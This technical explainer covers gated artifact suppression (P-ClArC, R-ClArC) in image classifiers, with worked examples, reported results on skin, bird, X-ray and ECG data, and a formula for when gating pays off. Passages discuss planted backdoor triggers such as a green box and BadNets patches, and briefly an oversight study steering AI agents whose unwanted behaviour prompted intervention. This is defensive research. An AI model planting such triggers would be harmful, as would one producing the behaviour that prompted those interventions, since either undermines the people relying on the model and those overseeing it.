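# Suppressing artifacts only in flagged inputs: does it preserve accuracy on clean data?

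## How suppressing an artifact costs accuracy on clean inputs

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on a feature that correlated with the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. Researchers call such a feature an artifact, a confounder or a spurious feature. Image classifiers learn artifacts easily because photographs show much besides their subject, such as watermarks, rulers, timestamps or the colour cast of one hospital's equipment.

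One remedy, suppression, removes the artifact's signal inside the trained network while the network processes an image. It takes little compute and needs no retraining. In its basic form it acts on every image, which tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs, meaning images that never contained the artifact.

The usual example comes from skin cancer, where some melanoma classifiers treat a visible band-aid as evidence against cancer because band-aids appeared only beside benign moles in their training photographs (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024, *Reactive Model Correction*). Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of a similar artifact, the coloured patches used as calibration charts in dermatology photographs. In their data from the public ISIC archive, 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) contained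 a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. They trained a standard classifier, then pasted patches into malignant test images. Its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it recognised, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this, since test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its bias. The same classifier was right on 99.9% of benign images with a patch, but on 78.8% after the researchers painted over the patches with artificial skin.

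### The artifact direction

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. If a layer has m numbers, they place each image at a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that the network encodes a concept such as "striped" or "has a band-aid" as a direction in this space, so that images with the concept lie further along it. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) as an estimate of such a direction. To estimate the direction for an artifact, researchers collect the layer's activations on images with and without the artifact, then look for the direction that leads from the images without it to the images with it.

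Two estimates of the artifact's direction are in common use, and they can differ a great deal. The older one comes from a linear classifier trained to separate inputs with the artifact from inputs without it. The classifier detects the artifact when w·a + b is above zero, where a is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and w is the estimated direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that w depends on which images are sampled and on randomness in the classifier's training.

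Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed the newer estimate, the pattern direction, for this purpose in *Navigating Neural Space*. This method regresses the activations on the label, rather than the label on the activations. For a yes-or-no label, the result is the mean activation with the artifact minus the mean activation without it.

A linear classifier and a difference of means can give different directions for the same artifact, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose a band-aid raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that lighting, which is unrelated to band-aids, raises or lowers both neurons by the same large amount. The lighting then hides the band-aid's effect on the first neuron, but subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the lighting and makes the band-aid easy to detect. A linear classifier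 will therefore learn weights near (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the change that a band-aid causes. The difference of means averages out the lighting and stays close to (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues found the same split in real networks. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the pattern direction was closer to the true change in activations, while the weight vector separated the two groups better. Bareeva and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each estimate and the change caused by adding the artifact to an otherwise identical image. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a ResNet18 network, the pattern direction scored 0.82 and the weight vector 0.10 for a green box in a synthetic image of a bird. The scores were 0.62 and 0.34 for light reflections on skin photographs, and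 only 0.41 and 0.22 for band-aids.

These favourable figures come from matched pairs of images. With artifact images taken as they occur in the skin dataset, the pattern direction for band-aids in an EfficientNet-B0 network scored −0.08, no better than a random direction. The pattern direction is usually the better estimate, but it can still be a bad one.

A classifier can also be accurate without isolating the object it was trained to recognise. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise 148 kinds of object from a network's activations. For each kind, they trained a second classifier only on images that the first had wrongly flagged, so it never saw the object. The second classifier still reached 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the first, and the two weight vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what the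 first classifier used was evidently scenery that tends to appear with the object.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, advise taking the images with the artifact and the images without it from a single class. If the images with a band-aid are all benign and those without one are a mix of benign and malignant, the difference between the groups includes part of the difference between benign and malignant, which suppression would also remove.

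Differences of means have since become common. *ConEx* (2026), a method for mapping which image regions matter to a classifier, uses them on the grounds that they withstand perturbation better than classifier weights. But Pahde and colleagues think the weight vector may be better for deciding whether a given image contains a concept, because it is optimised to separate images with the concept from those without it.

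### Projecting the artifact out

Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, is the main example of suppression. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a title that refers to a horse which seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The method inserts one extra step after a chosen layer:

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here a is the activation vector of the current image, v is the artifact direction scaled to length 1, and z is the mean activation of clean images. The product vᵀ(a − z) is the distance of a from z along v. Multiplying it by v and subtracting the result from a removes that distance and leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged. Every image then has the same position along v, so the rest of the network can no longer use that position to tell images apart.

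In the same two-neuron layer, with v = (1, 0) and a clean mean of z = (1, 3), suppose the rest of the network labels a mole malignant when the second neuron exceeds the first by more than 2. A malignant mole without a band-aid has activations (1, 5), a difference of 4, so the network labels it correctly. A band-aid that raises the first neuron by 4 changes the activations to (5, 5), which reduces the difference to 0, and the network labels the mole benign. P-ClArC computes vᵀ(a − z) = 5 − 1 = 4 and subtracts 4 × (1, 0), which restores the activations to (1, 5) and the label to malignant. For the same mole without the band-aid, vᵀ(a − z) = 0, so P-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged.

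The method assumes that adding the artifact to an image raises its activation along v. It also assumes that the network encodes all other concepts at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. If this second assumption holds, clean images all lie close to z along v, and the projection barely changes them.

### When clean inputs move

Now suppose that the first neuron responds to both band-aids and pale skin, and that pale skin is real evidence for a benign mole. An image of a benign mole on very pale skin, with no band-aid, may then also have activations (5, 5). The uncorrected network correctly labels it benign. P-ClArC moves the activations to (1, 5), as before, and the label changes to malignant. It treats this image and the one with a band-aid the same way because its formula uses only the activations, which are identical.

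If the rest of the network is linear with weights w, suppressing the artifact changes the score by −(w·v) × vᵀ(a − z). The first factor measures how much the network relies on the artifact direction v, so it is nonzero in any network that needs correcting. Harm to clean images therefore depends on their spread along v (the second factor) and on how close they lie to the decision boundary.

Bareeva and colleagues examined that spread in 2024 by plotting 500 clean images along v. In a network trained on dermatology images, clean photographs with pale skin or white patches lay far along the direction for light reflections. The overlap was worse in a network trained on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. The researchers had added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever an image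 contained a green box. Clean images of class 1 also lay well along the green-box direction.

Such overlap can come from the training data. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that concepts which often appear together in photographs of celebrities, such as beards and neckties, get similar directions, so removing one may alter the other. Overlap can also occur between an artifact of one class and a feature of another. If hurdles are an artifact for recognising horses, their direction may overlap with that of stripes, which a network needs to recognise zebras.

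A poor estimate of v distorts clean inputs even when the network represents the concepts separately. If we replace v = (1, 0) in the example with (0.8, −0.6), a direction 37 degrees off, the clean malignant mole at (1, 5) moves to (1.96, 4.28). The second neuron then exceeds the first by 2.32 instead of 4, barely above the threshold of 2. The mole is still classified as malignant, but one somewhat nearer the threshold could have been misclassified.

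### The two test sets

Evaluating a correction requires two sets of test images. One contains no artifact and shows how much accuracy the network loses when the artifact is suppressed. In the other, experimenters insert the artifact to test whether the network still depends on it. They insert it because images that naturally contain the artifact tend to belong to the class associated with it, where relying on the artifact gives the right answer.

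The percentages below come from Bareeva and colleagues' 2024 experiments and compare the uncorrected network with the same network with P-ClArC always on. In the skin dataset, they suppressed three artifacts (band-aids, skin markers and reflections) and inserted reflections into every image of the second test set.

| Dataset and network | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, suppressed | Artifact, uncorrected | Artifact, suppressed |
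|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 20.1 | 56.8 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 57.9 | 51.7 |

Clean accuracy fell in all six cases, by between 8 and 59 percentage points. A test on clean inputs alone would therefore favor the uncorrected networks, which fail badly once the artifact appears. After suppression, the first network in the table had probably stopped classifying, although its accuracy on the artifact set alone would suggest a complete fix. The published figures fit a test set of 33 green-box birds, all of class 0, and 167 clean birds. On such a set, a classifier that assigned every bird to class 0 would score exactly 100.0% on the green-box birds and 40.1% on the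 clean ones. The second row fits a network that assigned every bird to class 1.

Suppression produced the intended tradeoff with VGG16 on the skin dataset, where accuracy rose 37 points on images with the artifact and fell 16 points on clean ones. In four of the six cases, accuracy fell on both sets, so the projection also failed in its main purpose of improving accuracy on images with the artifact.

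Some studies divide the test images more finely. Delzer and Bender report accuracy for each of the four combinations of class and artifact, along with the average and the lowest of the four. One of their uncorrected networks correctly classified 97.5% of validation images that shared the training bias, but 51.1% of a test set in which the four groups were equally large.

### Gates, detectors and their errors

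If the harm comes from moving clean images, an obvious response is to leave them unchanged. A gate is a rule that determines, for each input, whether suppression applies. A simple gate suppresses only when the network predicts the class that the artifact favours. A more direct gate uses a detector, a classifier trained to recognise whether the artifact is present. If the detector finds the artifact, the network continues from h(a); otherwise it continues from a, as if no correction existed. R-ClArC, the gated version of P-ClArC that Bareeva and colleagues proposed, can work this way. Its detector is a linear classifier on the activations of the same layer, so it uses the classifier weights to find the artifact and the pattern direction to remove it.

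A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of artifact inputs that it misses. If it flags 50 of 1,000 clean images and misses 10 of 100 images with a band-aid, its FPR is 5% and its FNR is 10%. When the detector misses an artifact, the artifact influences the prediction at full strength, and when it flags a clean image, that image undergoes the projection. In the two-neuron example, a detector that flagged every image whose first neuron exceeded 3 would catch the malignant mole with the band-aid at (5, 5), but it would also flag the benign mole on pale skin at the same point. Suppression would then change the benign mole's correct label to malignant. Always-on suppression is equivalent to using a detector with an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0%, and the uncorrected network is equivalent to using one with an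 FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100%.

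## The case for gating: correct only the inputs that need it

Bareeva and colleagues argued for gating in 2024 because suppressing artifacts in every input causes two problems. First, artifact directions overlap with valid features, though a better estimate of the direction can reduce this overlap. Second, the same feature can be an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another, which would remain a problem even with perfect estimates.

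Their example concerns horses and zebras. If many training photographs of horses show hurdles, a network can learn to recognise a horse by the hurdle, and partly by the hurdle's stripes. Stripes are therefore an artifact for the horse class, but they are the best evidence available for zebras. Suppressing stripes in every photograph would stop the network from mistaking hurdles for horses, but it would also make zebras hard to tell from horses. Measuring the stripe direction more precisely would not help, since the network uses that same direction to recognise zebras. Bareeva and colleagues propose to suppress the hurdle only when the network predicts "horse" and a hurdle is present, and to leave photographs of zebras unchanged.

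This approach, called reactive model correction, is based on the expectation that the uncorrected network already handles clean images well, so clean images are best left uncorrected.

### Two passes through the network

R-ClArC processes an image in up to two passes. In the first pass the uncorrected network runs as usual and produces a prediction, along with the activations a at the layer where suppression would act. A rule r then selects which of the known artifacts to remove from this image x. The selection r(x) may contain one artifact, several or none. If it contains none, the first prediction stands. Otherwise R-ClArC projects the selected artifacts out of a and runs the remaining layers again from the result:

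h_r(a) = h̃(a, r(x)) if r(x) contains at least one artifact; otherwise h_r(a) = a

The second pass takes little compute when suppression acts late in the network. Bareeva and colleagues applied it after the last convolutional layer, so only the final classification layers run twice.

The function h̃ extends P-ClArC to several artifacts at once:

h̃(a, C′) = a − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ (a − z)

C′ is the set of selected artifacts, the columns of the matrix V are their directions, and z is the mean activation of images that contain none of them. Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula by finding the point closest to a that has the same position as z along every selected direction.

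The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between artifact directions, which are rarely at right angles to one another. Suppose a − z = (3, 4, 2), and the two artifact directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The distances along them are 3 and 5. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0, 0) and then 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give (−3, 0, 2), which overshoots on the first neuron because both directions include it. The formula gives (0, 0, 2), which matches the clean mean along both directions and is unchanged elsewhere.

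R-ClArC therefore chooses which artifacts to suppress as well as which images to correct. If a network has learned ten artifacts and a photograph contains one of them, always-on suppression removes ten directions from the activations, while R-ClArC with an accurate rule removes one.

### Which condition triggers the correction

The class gate removes an artifact whenever the first pass predicts a class that the artifact favours. The reasoning is that an artifact does harm by pulling images towards its own class, so a prediction of any other class means the pull has failed. The rule needs no detector, but it also applies the correction to every clean image that truly belongs to the class.

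The detector gate has one detector per artifact and removes each artifact whose detector fires. The detectors use activations from the layer where suppression acts, so this gate can in principle act before the rest of the network runs. A combined gate removes an artifact only if its detector fires and the network predicts a class that the artifact favours.

Bareeva and colleagues also describe three finer conditions for correcting an image, which they did not test. A relevance gate would use an attribution method, which divides a prediction's score among the pixels or neurons that produced it. It would correct an image only when the artifact had contributed to the prediction, so a band-aid that did not affect the prediction would need no correction. A strategy gate would group images by how the network reaches its answer and correct those in groups that people had marked as undesirable. A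 human expert could also look at such evidence for a single image and trigger the correction by hand. Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC for suppression throughout, but any of these rules could also control other methods of erasing a concept.

A toy example in their supplement has only three input numbers. Clean points cluster around (0, 8, 0) in Class 1 and (6, 1, 1) in Class 2. Class 1 also contains points with two artifacts, clustered around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). If the clean points of Class 1 serve as the comparison group, the artifact directions are roughly (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). Their difference is (0, 7, 0), so removing both also removes the second coordinate, on which the two clean classes differ by 7. A Class 2 point at (6, 1, 1) moves to about (5.8, 8.0, −0.7). P-ClArC pushed many Class 2 points across the decision boundary of a small trained network in this way. The class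 gate skipped points that the network had assigned to Class 2, and the detector gate skipped points on which neither detector fired. Both gates preserved the network's accuracy.

### The 2024 experiments

Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images. The first is the two-class bird dataset with the green box, which they call a backdoor. The second, the shortcut dataset, has ten classes of birds and ten artifacts, all background objects. Half the training images of class 0 contained one to ten of these artifacts, and no other class contained any. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in the beak, which encouraged the network to rely on the artifacts instead of the bird. The researchers put at least ten background objects of some kind in every image to keep the network from relying on the number of objects.

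The third dataset, ISIC2019, contains 25,331 skin photographs in eight classes, and its artifacts arose naturally. Band-aids appear with ordinary moles, light reflections with benign keratosis (a harmless growth), and skin markers with both. The class gate therefore removed band-aids and skin markers when the network predicted a mole, and skin markers and reflections when it predicted a keratosis.

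For each set they trained a ResNet18, a VGG16 and an EfficientNet-B0. They estimated the artifact directions from matched pairs of images, the method more favourable to suppression. The detectors were linear support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, trained on all available images with the artifact and a sample without it. On a held-out fifth of this data, accuracy ranged from 88.6% for one background object in VGG16 to 100% for band-aids or skin markers in some networks. Accuracy on the green box was between 90.1% and 94.1%. These figures don't separate missed artifacts from false alarms, which affect a gate differently.

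### Clean accuracy

The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Always on | Class gate | Detector gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Shortcut, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
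| Shortcut, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Shortcut, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

The detector gate recovered at least 90% of the accuracy lost to always-on suppression in all nine cases. Its largest clean-accuracy loss was 4.2 points, for VGG16 on the shortcut birds, where any of ten detectors could misfire on a clean image. On the skin photographs it lost 0.3, 0.3 and 1.8 points, compared with 22.3, 15.7 and 33.8 for always-on suppression.

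Accuracy understates the harm of always-on suppression on the skin photographs because about half of them show ordinary moles, so a network can score above 50% by always answering "mole". The F1 score shows the harm more clearly because it combines precision and recall for each class and here counts all eight classes equally. Always-on suppression cut EfficientNet-B0's F1 score from 82.0 to 8.5. A network that assigned every photograph to one class containing 51.5% of them would get the same score, because its F1 score would be 68 for that class and 0 for the other seven. With the detector gate, EfficientNet-B0 scored 79.8.

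Always-on suppression of ten artifacts also made two of the three shortcut networks give the same answer for every bird. The published figures fit a test set of 66 birds with artifacts and 934 clean birds, where 34 of the clean birds are in class 0. A network that assigned every bird to class 0 would score 3.6% on the clean birds, which is the published figure for ResNet18. Assigning every bird to any other single class would score 10.7%, which is the figure for EfficientNet-B0. Gating prevented this collapse, so the large benefit in the shortcut rows is measured against a very poor alternative.

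The class gate failed badly in one case, ResNet18 on the backdoor birds. In that network the green-box direction overlaps with the features of class 1, and suppression makes the network classify clean class 1 birds as class 0. The class gate applies suppression whenever the network predicts class 1, which includes those birds, so accuracy was 40.1%, the same as with always-on suppression. The gate spared only clean class 0 birds, which suppression did not harm. The detector gate, which responds to the green box itself, kept accuracy at 97.6%.

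The average over ten classes hides a smaller version of the same failure in the EfficientNet-B0 row for the shortcut birds. The class gate lowered accuracy there by 3.2 points, or 30 of the 934 clean birds. The gate can change only images that the network first assigned to class 0, so every correct answer it lost was for one of the 34 clean birds in that class. At least 30 of those 34 therefore went from right to wrong.

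### Accuracy on images with the artifact

A gate that never triggers would preserve clean accuracy, so the next table gives accuracy, in percent, on images that contain an artifact. The skin photographs appear twice, once as the clean test images with a reflection pasted into each, and once as the photographs in which artifacts occurred naturally.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Always on | Class gate | Detector gate | Both |
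|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| Backdoor, EfficientNet-B0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Shortcut, ResNet18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shortcut, VGG16 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Shortcut, EfficientNet-B0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skin, inserted, ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
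| Skin, inserted, VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Skin, inserted, EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| Skin, natural, ResNet18 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Skin, natural, VGG16 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Skin, natural, EfficientNet-B0 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |

Gating's best result is in the first row, where the detector gate raised ResNet18's accuracy on green-box birds from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered its accuracy on clean birds by 1.2 points. The 100% accuracy under always-on suppression came from a network that assigned nearly every bird to class 0.

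The two other backdoor networks show the limits of gating. For VGG16, no gate improved on the uncorrected accuracy of 27.3% (9 of 33 green-box birds). Always-on suppression had made this network assign every bird to class 1, the same wrong answer that the green box produces. The class gate corrected only birds already predicted as class 1, and these stayed in class 1, so it changed no predictions. The detector gate found the green box and applied the projection, which reduced the number of correctly classified birds from nine to one. An oracle gate, which always correctly identifies whether the box is present, would have scored 0%.

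*InstantForget* (2026) suggests that such failures are common for backdoors. It reports an audit of projection against four types of trigger, the hidden signals that attackers plant in training data to control a network's answers. For each type, the audit tested 54 projection settings with three random seeds and selected the best tradeoff between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy. The share of triggered images that still produced the attacker's chosen answer fell to 14% for BadNets, which usually uses a small visible patch much like the green box, but remained at 68%, 89% and 94% for the other three. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 points in any of them, so a gate could have recovered little accuracy and would not have removed more of the backdoor.

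EfficientNet-B0 fails differently on the shortcut birds. The uncorrected network classified 97.0% of the birds with artifacts correctly, as expected when the artifacts indicate the correct class. Correction should have made it recognise the same birds by their beaks, but accuracy fell to 1.5% or below under every gate. The gates correctly triggered on images with artifacts, but the projection then removed too much. Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely each artifact direction matched the average features of each class in this network. One artifact had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with class 2, 0.70 with class 0 and −0.80 with class 4, and most of the others also overlapped strongly with several classes. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that even if suppression reaches only images with the artifact, it may still alter valid features in them.

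The other two shortcut networks kept their accuracy of 97 to 100%, but this is weak evidence that the correction worked. All the birds with artifacts belong to class 0, and always-on suppression made ResNet18 assign everything to that same class.

### The claim about reflections

On the skin photographs with inserted reflections, R-ClArC did not always beat the uncorrected networks, although Bareeva and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" them. With the detector gate, ResNet18 scored 46.2%, below the uncorrected network's 50.1%, and with the combined gate it was ahead by only 0.2 points. The other seven combinations of gate and network beat the uncorrected accuracy, some by a wide margin.

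The F1 scores are much less favourable. The detector gate lowered F1 in all three networks, from 50.2 to 43.8 in ResNet18, from 17.7 to 15.4 in VGG16 and from 57.1 to 45.1 in EfficientNet-B0. Of the nine combinations, three had a higher F1 score than the uncorrected network, one matched it and five were lower. Where accuracy rises and F1 falls, the correction has probably shifted predictions towards the common classes at the expense of the rarer ones.

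Reflections did the most harm in VGG16, and suppression did the most good there. The detector gate raised its accuracy only from 20.1% to 27.6%, about a fifth of the gain from always-on suppression. Every test image contained a reflection, so a working gate would have triggered on all of them. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the gate failing to trigger when needed, and another of their measurements supports this. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels, to calculate how much of each prediction came from the region of the artifact. The share was 46.3% in the uncorrected network, 21.1% with always-on suppression and 38.6% with the detector gate. The reflection detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out photographs, but it was trained on natural reflections and the test images had pasted ones.

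The class gate did much better on the same images, at 47.7%, and had the highest F1 score of any version, 32.1 against 24.3 for always-on suppression. This is probably because reflections are associated with benign keratosis, so a network misled by a reflection tends to predict keratosis, which triggers the class gate. In the backdoor results for ResNet18, by contrast, the class gate was the worst choice for clean images.

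Results on photographs with natural artifacts are less informative. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 56 such images, so one photograph changes accuracy by 1.8 points, and the differences for ResNet18 and VGG16 amount to three photographs or fewer. EfficientNet-B0's drop from 83.9% to about 60% is too large to be noise, and it occurred with every gate and with always-on suppression. A high score on these images also doesn't show that a network has stopped relying on the artifacts.

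Relevance in the artifact region is not a safe substitute for accuracy either. For VGG16 on the backdoor birds, the class gate halved this relevance from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy on both clean and green-box birds did not change. The attribution method assigned the same predictions to different pixels.

### A second test on medical data

A year later, some of the same researchers tried gating on a wider set of medical problems. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to correct a network that had learned an artifact they had planted. In ISIC2019, they drew a black circle, like the rim of a microscope's field of view, on 20% of the melanoma images. In HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, they added a timestamp to 10% of those that showed disease. Among 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert, they brightened 10%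 of those with an enlarged heart. In PTB-XL, a set of 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, they added static noise to one channel in half the recordings of patients with a thickened left heart chamber.

They tested the corrected networks on clean examples and on examples of every class with the artifact inserted. They applied P-ClArC both to every input and only to inputs that met a condition, such as the artifact being present according to the CAV. The gated version is called rP-ClArC. They also tested two methods that fine-tune the network. RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to the artifact direction, and RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) penalizes attention to the pixels that the artifact covers.

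Each cell below gives accuracy on clean examples, then on examples with the artifact, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, always on | rP-ClArC, gated | RR-ClArC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 86 / 76 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 | 82 / 64 |
| Skin, ViT | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 |
| Digestive tract, ResNet50 | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
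| Digestive tract, VGG16 | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 95 |
| Digestive tract, ViT | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet50 | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 79 |
| Chest X-ray, VGG16 | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 | 83 / 82 |
| Chest X-ray, ViT | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 |
| ECG, XResNet1d50 | 96 / 94 | 96 / 96 | 96 / 96 | 96 / 96 |

In the six rows for ResNet50 and VGG16, always-on suppression lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 43 points. Gated suppression lowered it by at most one point, and its accuracy on examples with the artifact was equal or one point higher. With the inserted reflections of 2024, by contrast, the detector gate lost most of the benefit in VGG16. Always-on P-ClArC lowered the digestive-tract network's clean accuracy from 97% to 83%, which does not fit the statement in *Ensuring medical AI safety* that every method kept clean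 accuracy high in the ResNet50 experiments.

In all six rows, RR-ClArC, which trains the network further, did better than gated suppression on examples with the artifact, by 3 to 16 points, while clean accuracy stayed within two points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that editing a trained network can remove a bad strategy but does not let the network learn a better one. However, RR-ClArC needs training data, computing time and a penalty strength chosen by trial on a validation set, all of which P-ClArC and its gated version avoid.

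For the vision transformer (ViT), an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, always-on suppression left clean accuracy unchanged, so gating had no loss to prevent. Suppression also raised accuracy on images with the artifact by only 1 to 7 points, and RR-ClArC did no better. Only RRR had a large effect. It raised accuracy on skin images with the black circle from 27% to 59% but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 4 points. RRR needs a mask that marks the artifact's pixels, so the researchers did not apply it to the brightness change, which covers the entire X-ray.

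In the ECG experiment, the planted noise barely changed overall accuracy, but it raised the share of patients without a thickened heart chamber whom the network wrongly labelled as having one. With noise in the recording, that share was 43% for the uncorrected network, 9% after RR-ClArC, and 2% after P-ClArC with or without the gate. Suppression did not measurably reduce clean accuracy, which was 96% throughout, and gating made no difference here.

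Overlapping groups of researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin ran both tests, and there are few independent checks. Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study covered P-ClArC and RR-ClArC but left out R-ClArC because it was too recent.

The 2025 experiments also used artifacts that are easy to detect. Pahde and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a linear classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the artifact higher than a randomly chosen one without it. AUROC was between 0.93 and 1.00 for the three planted image artifacts in every network and layer they tried, and about as high for naturally occurring band-aids and rulers. For pacemakers, which are more common in chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart, it ranged from 0.70 in an early layer of VGG16 to 0.98 in a later one, and was 0.86 in the vision transformer.

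## The case that gating moves the cost onto detector errors

Gating preserved clean accuracy in the 2024 and 2025 experiments because its detectors rarely flagged clean images, or because flagging them did little harm. But a flagged clean image still undergoes suppression, and a missed artifact still misleads the network, so one can argue that gating turns the accuracy loss from suppression into a loss from detector errors rather than removing it.

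This view appears as a caveat in work that favours gating and in formal accounts of systems that correct only what they flag, but no organised camp defends it. Bareeva and colleagues write in their limitations section that a gate's condition may be inaccurate and so fail to trigger correction when an image needs it. They do not mention the opposite error there, correcting a clean image.

The sources that come closest to stating this outright concern language models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents whose unwanted behaviour made an overseer step in. The researchers changed an agent's activations along a chosen direction, but only when a gate fired. In one model, a direction derived from the behaviour worked and two control directions had no effect. In another, a control direction for style cut the overseer's interventions by 89%, against 63% for the behaviour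 direction. The gate fired in the same cases whichever direction the researchers used, and the paper concludes that "selectivity lives in the gate". If so, such a system is only as selective as its gate. But the gate never fired off target in these experiments, so they cannot show how much harm a false alarm does.

### Splitting the loss and the gain

Let p be the prevalence, the share of all inputs that contain the artifact. Suppose that applying suppression to every input lowers accuracy on clean inputs by D percentage points and raises accuracy on artifact inputs by B percentage points.

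Both are net figures, and suppression can correct some answers while making others in the same group wrong. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, counted these changes separately for a related method. They trained a gate to remove movement artifacts from skin conductance recordings, then tested whether this helped classifiers distinguish recordings made before a loss of balance in virtual reality from those made after it. On average, 92.83% of predictions stayed the same, 3.46% became correct and 3.71% became incorrect, a net change of −0.25 points.

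A detector divides the clean inputs into those it flags, whose share is the FPR, and those it leaves alone. D is the weighted average of the losses in the two groups:

D = FPR × D(flagged) + (1 − FPR) × D(unflagged)

It divides the artifact inputs in the same way, into those it catches and those it misses, whose share is the FNR:

B = (1 − FNR) × B(caught) + FNR × B(missed)

Always-on suppression incurs both parts of D and obtains both parts of B. A gate changes only what the detector flags, so its clean-accuracy loss is FPR × D(flagged) and its gain on artifact inputs is (1 − FNR) × B(caught). Weighting each group by its share of all inputs gives the change in overall accuracy relative to the uncorrected model:

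Always on: p × B − (1 − p) × D

Gated: p × (1 − FNR) × B(caught) − (1 − p) × FPR × D(flagged)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that gating beats always-on suppression when

(1 − p) × (1 − FPR) × D(unflagged) > p × FNR × B(missed)

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents by leaving clean inputs alone. The right side is the benefit that it forgoes on the artifacts it misses. Gating beats the uncorrected model when

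p × (1 − FNR) × B(caught) > (1 − p) × FPR × D(flagged)

Gating improves on no suppression only if the benefit on caught artifacts exceeds the harm from false alarms. A gate can fail this test and still easily beat always-on suppression, which may perform very poorly.

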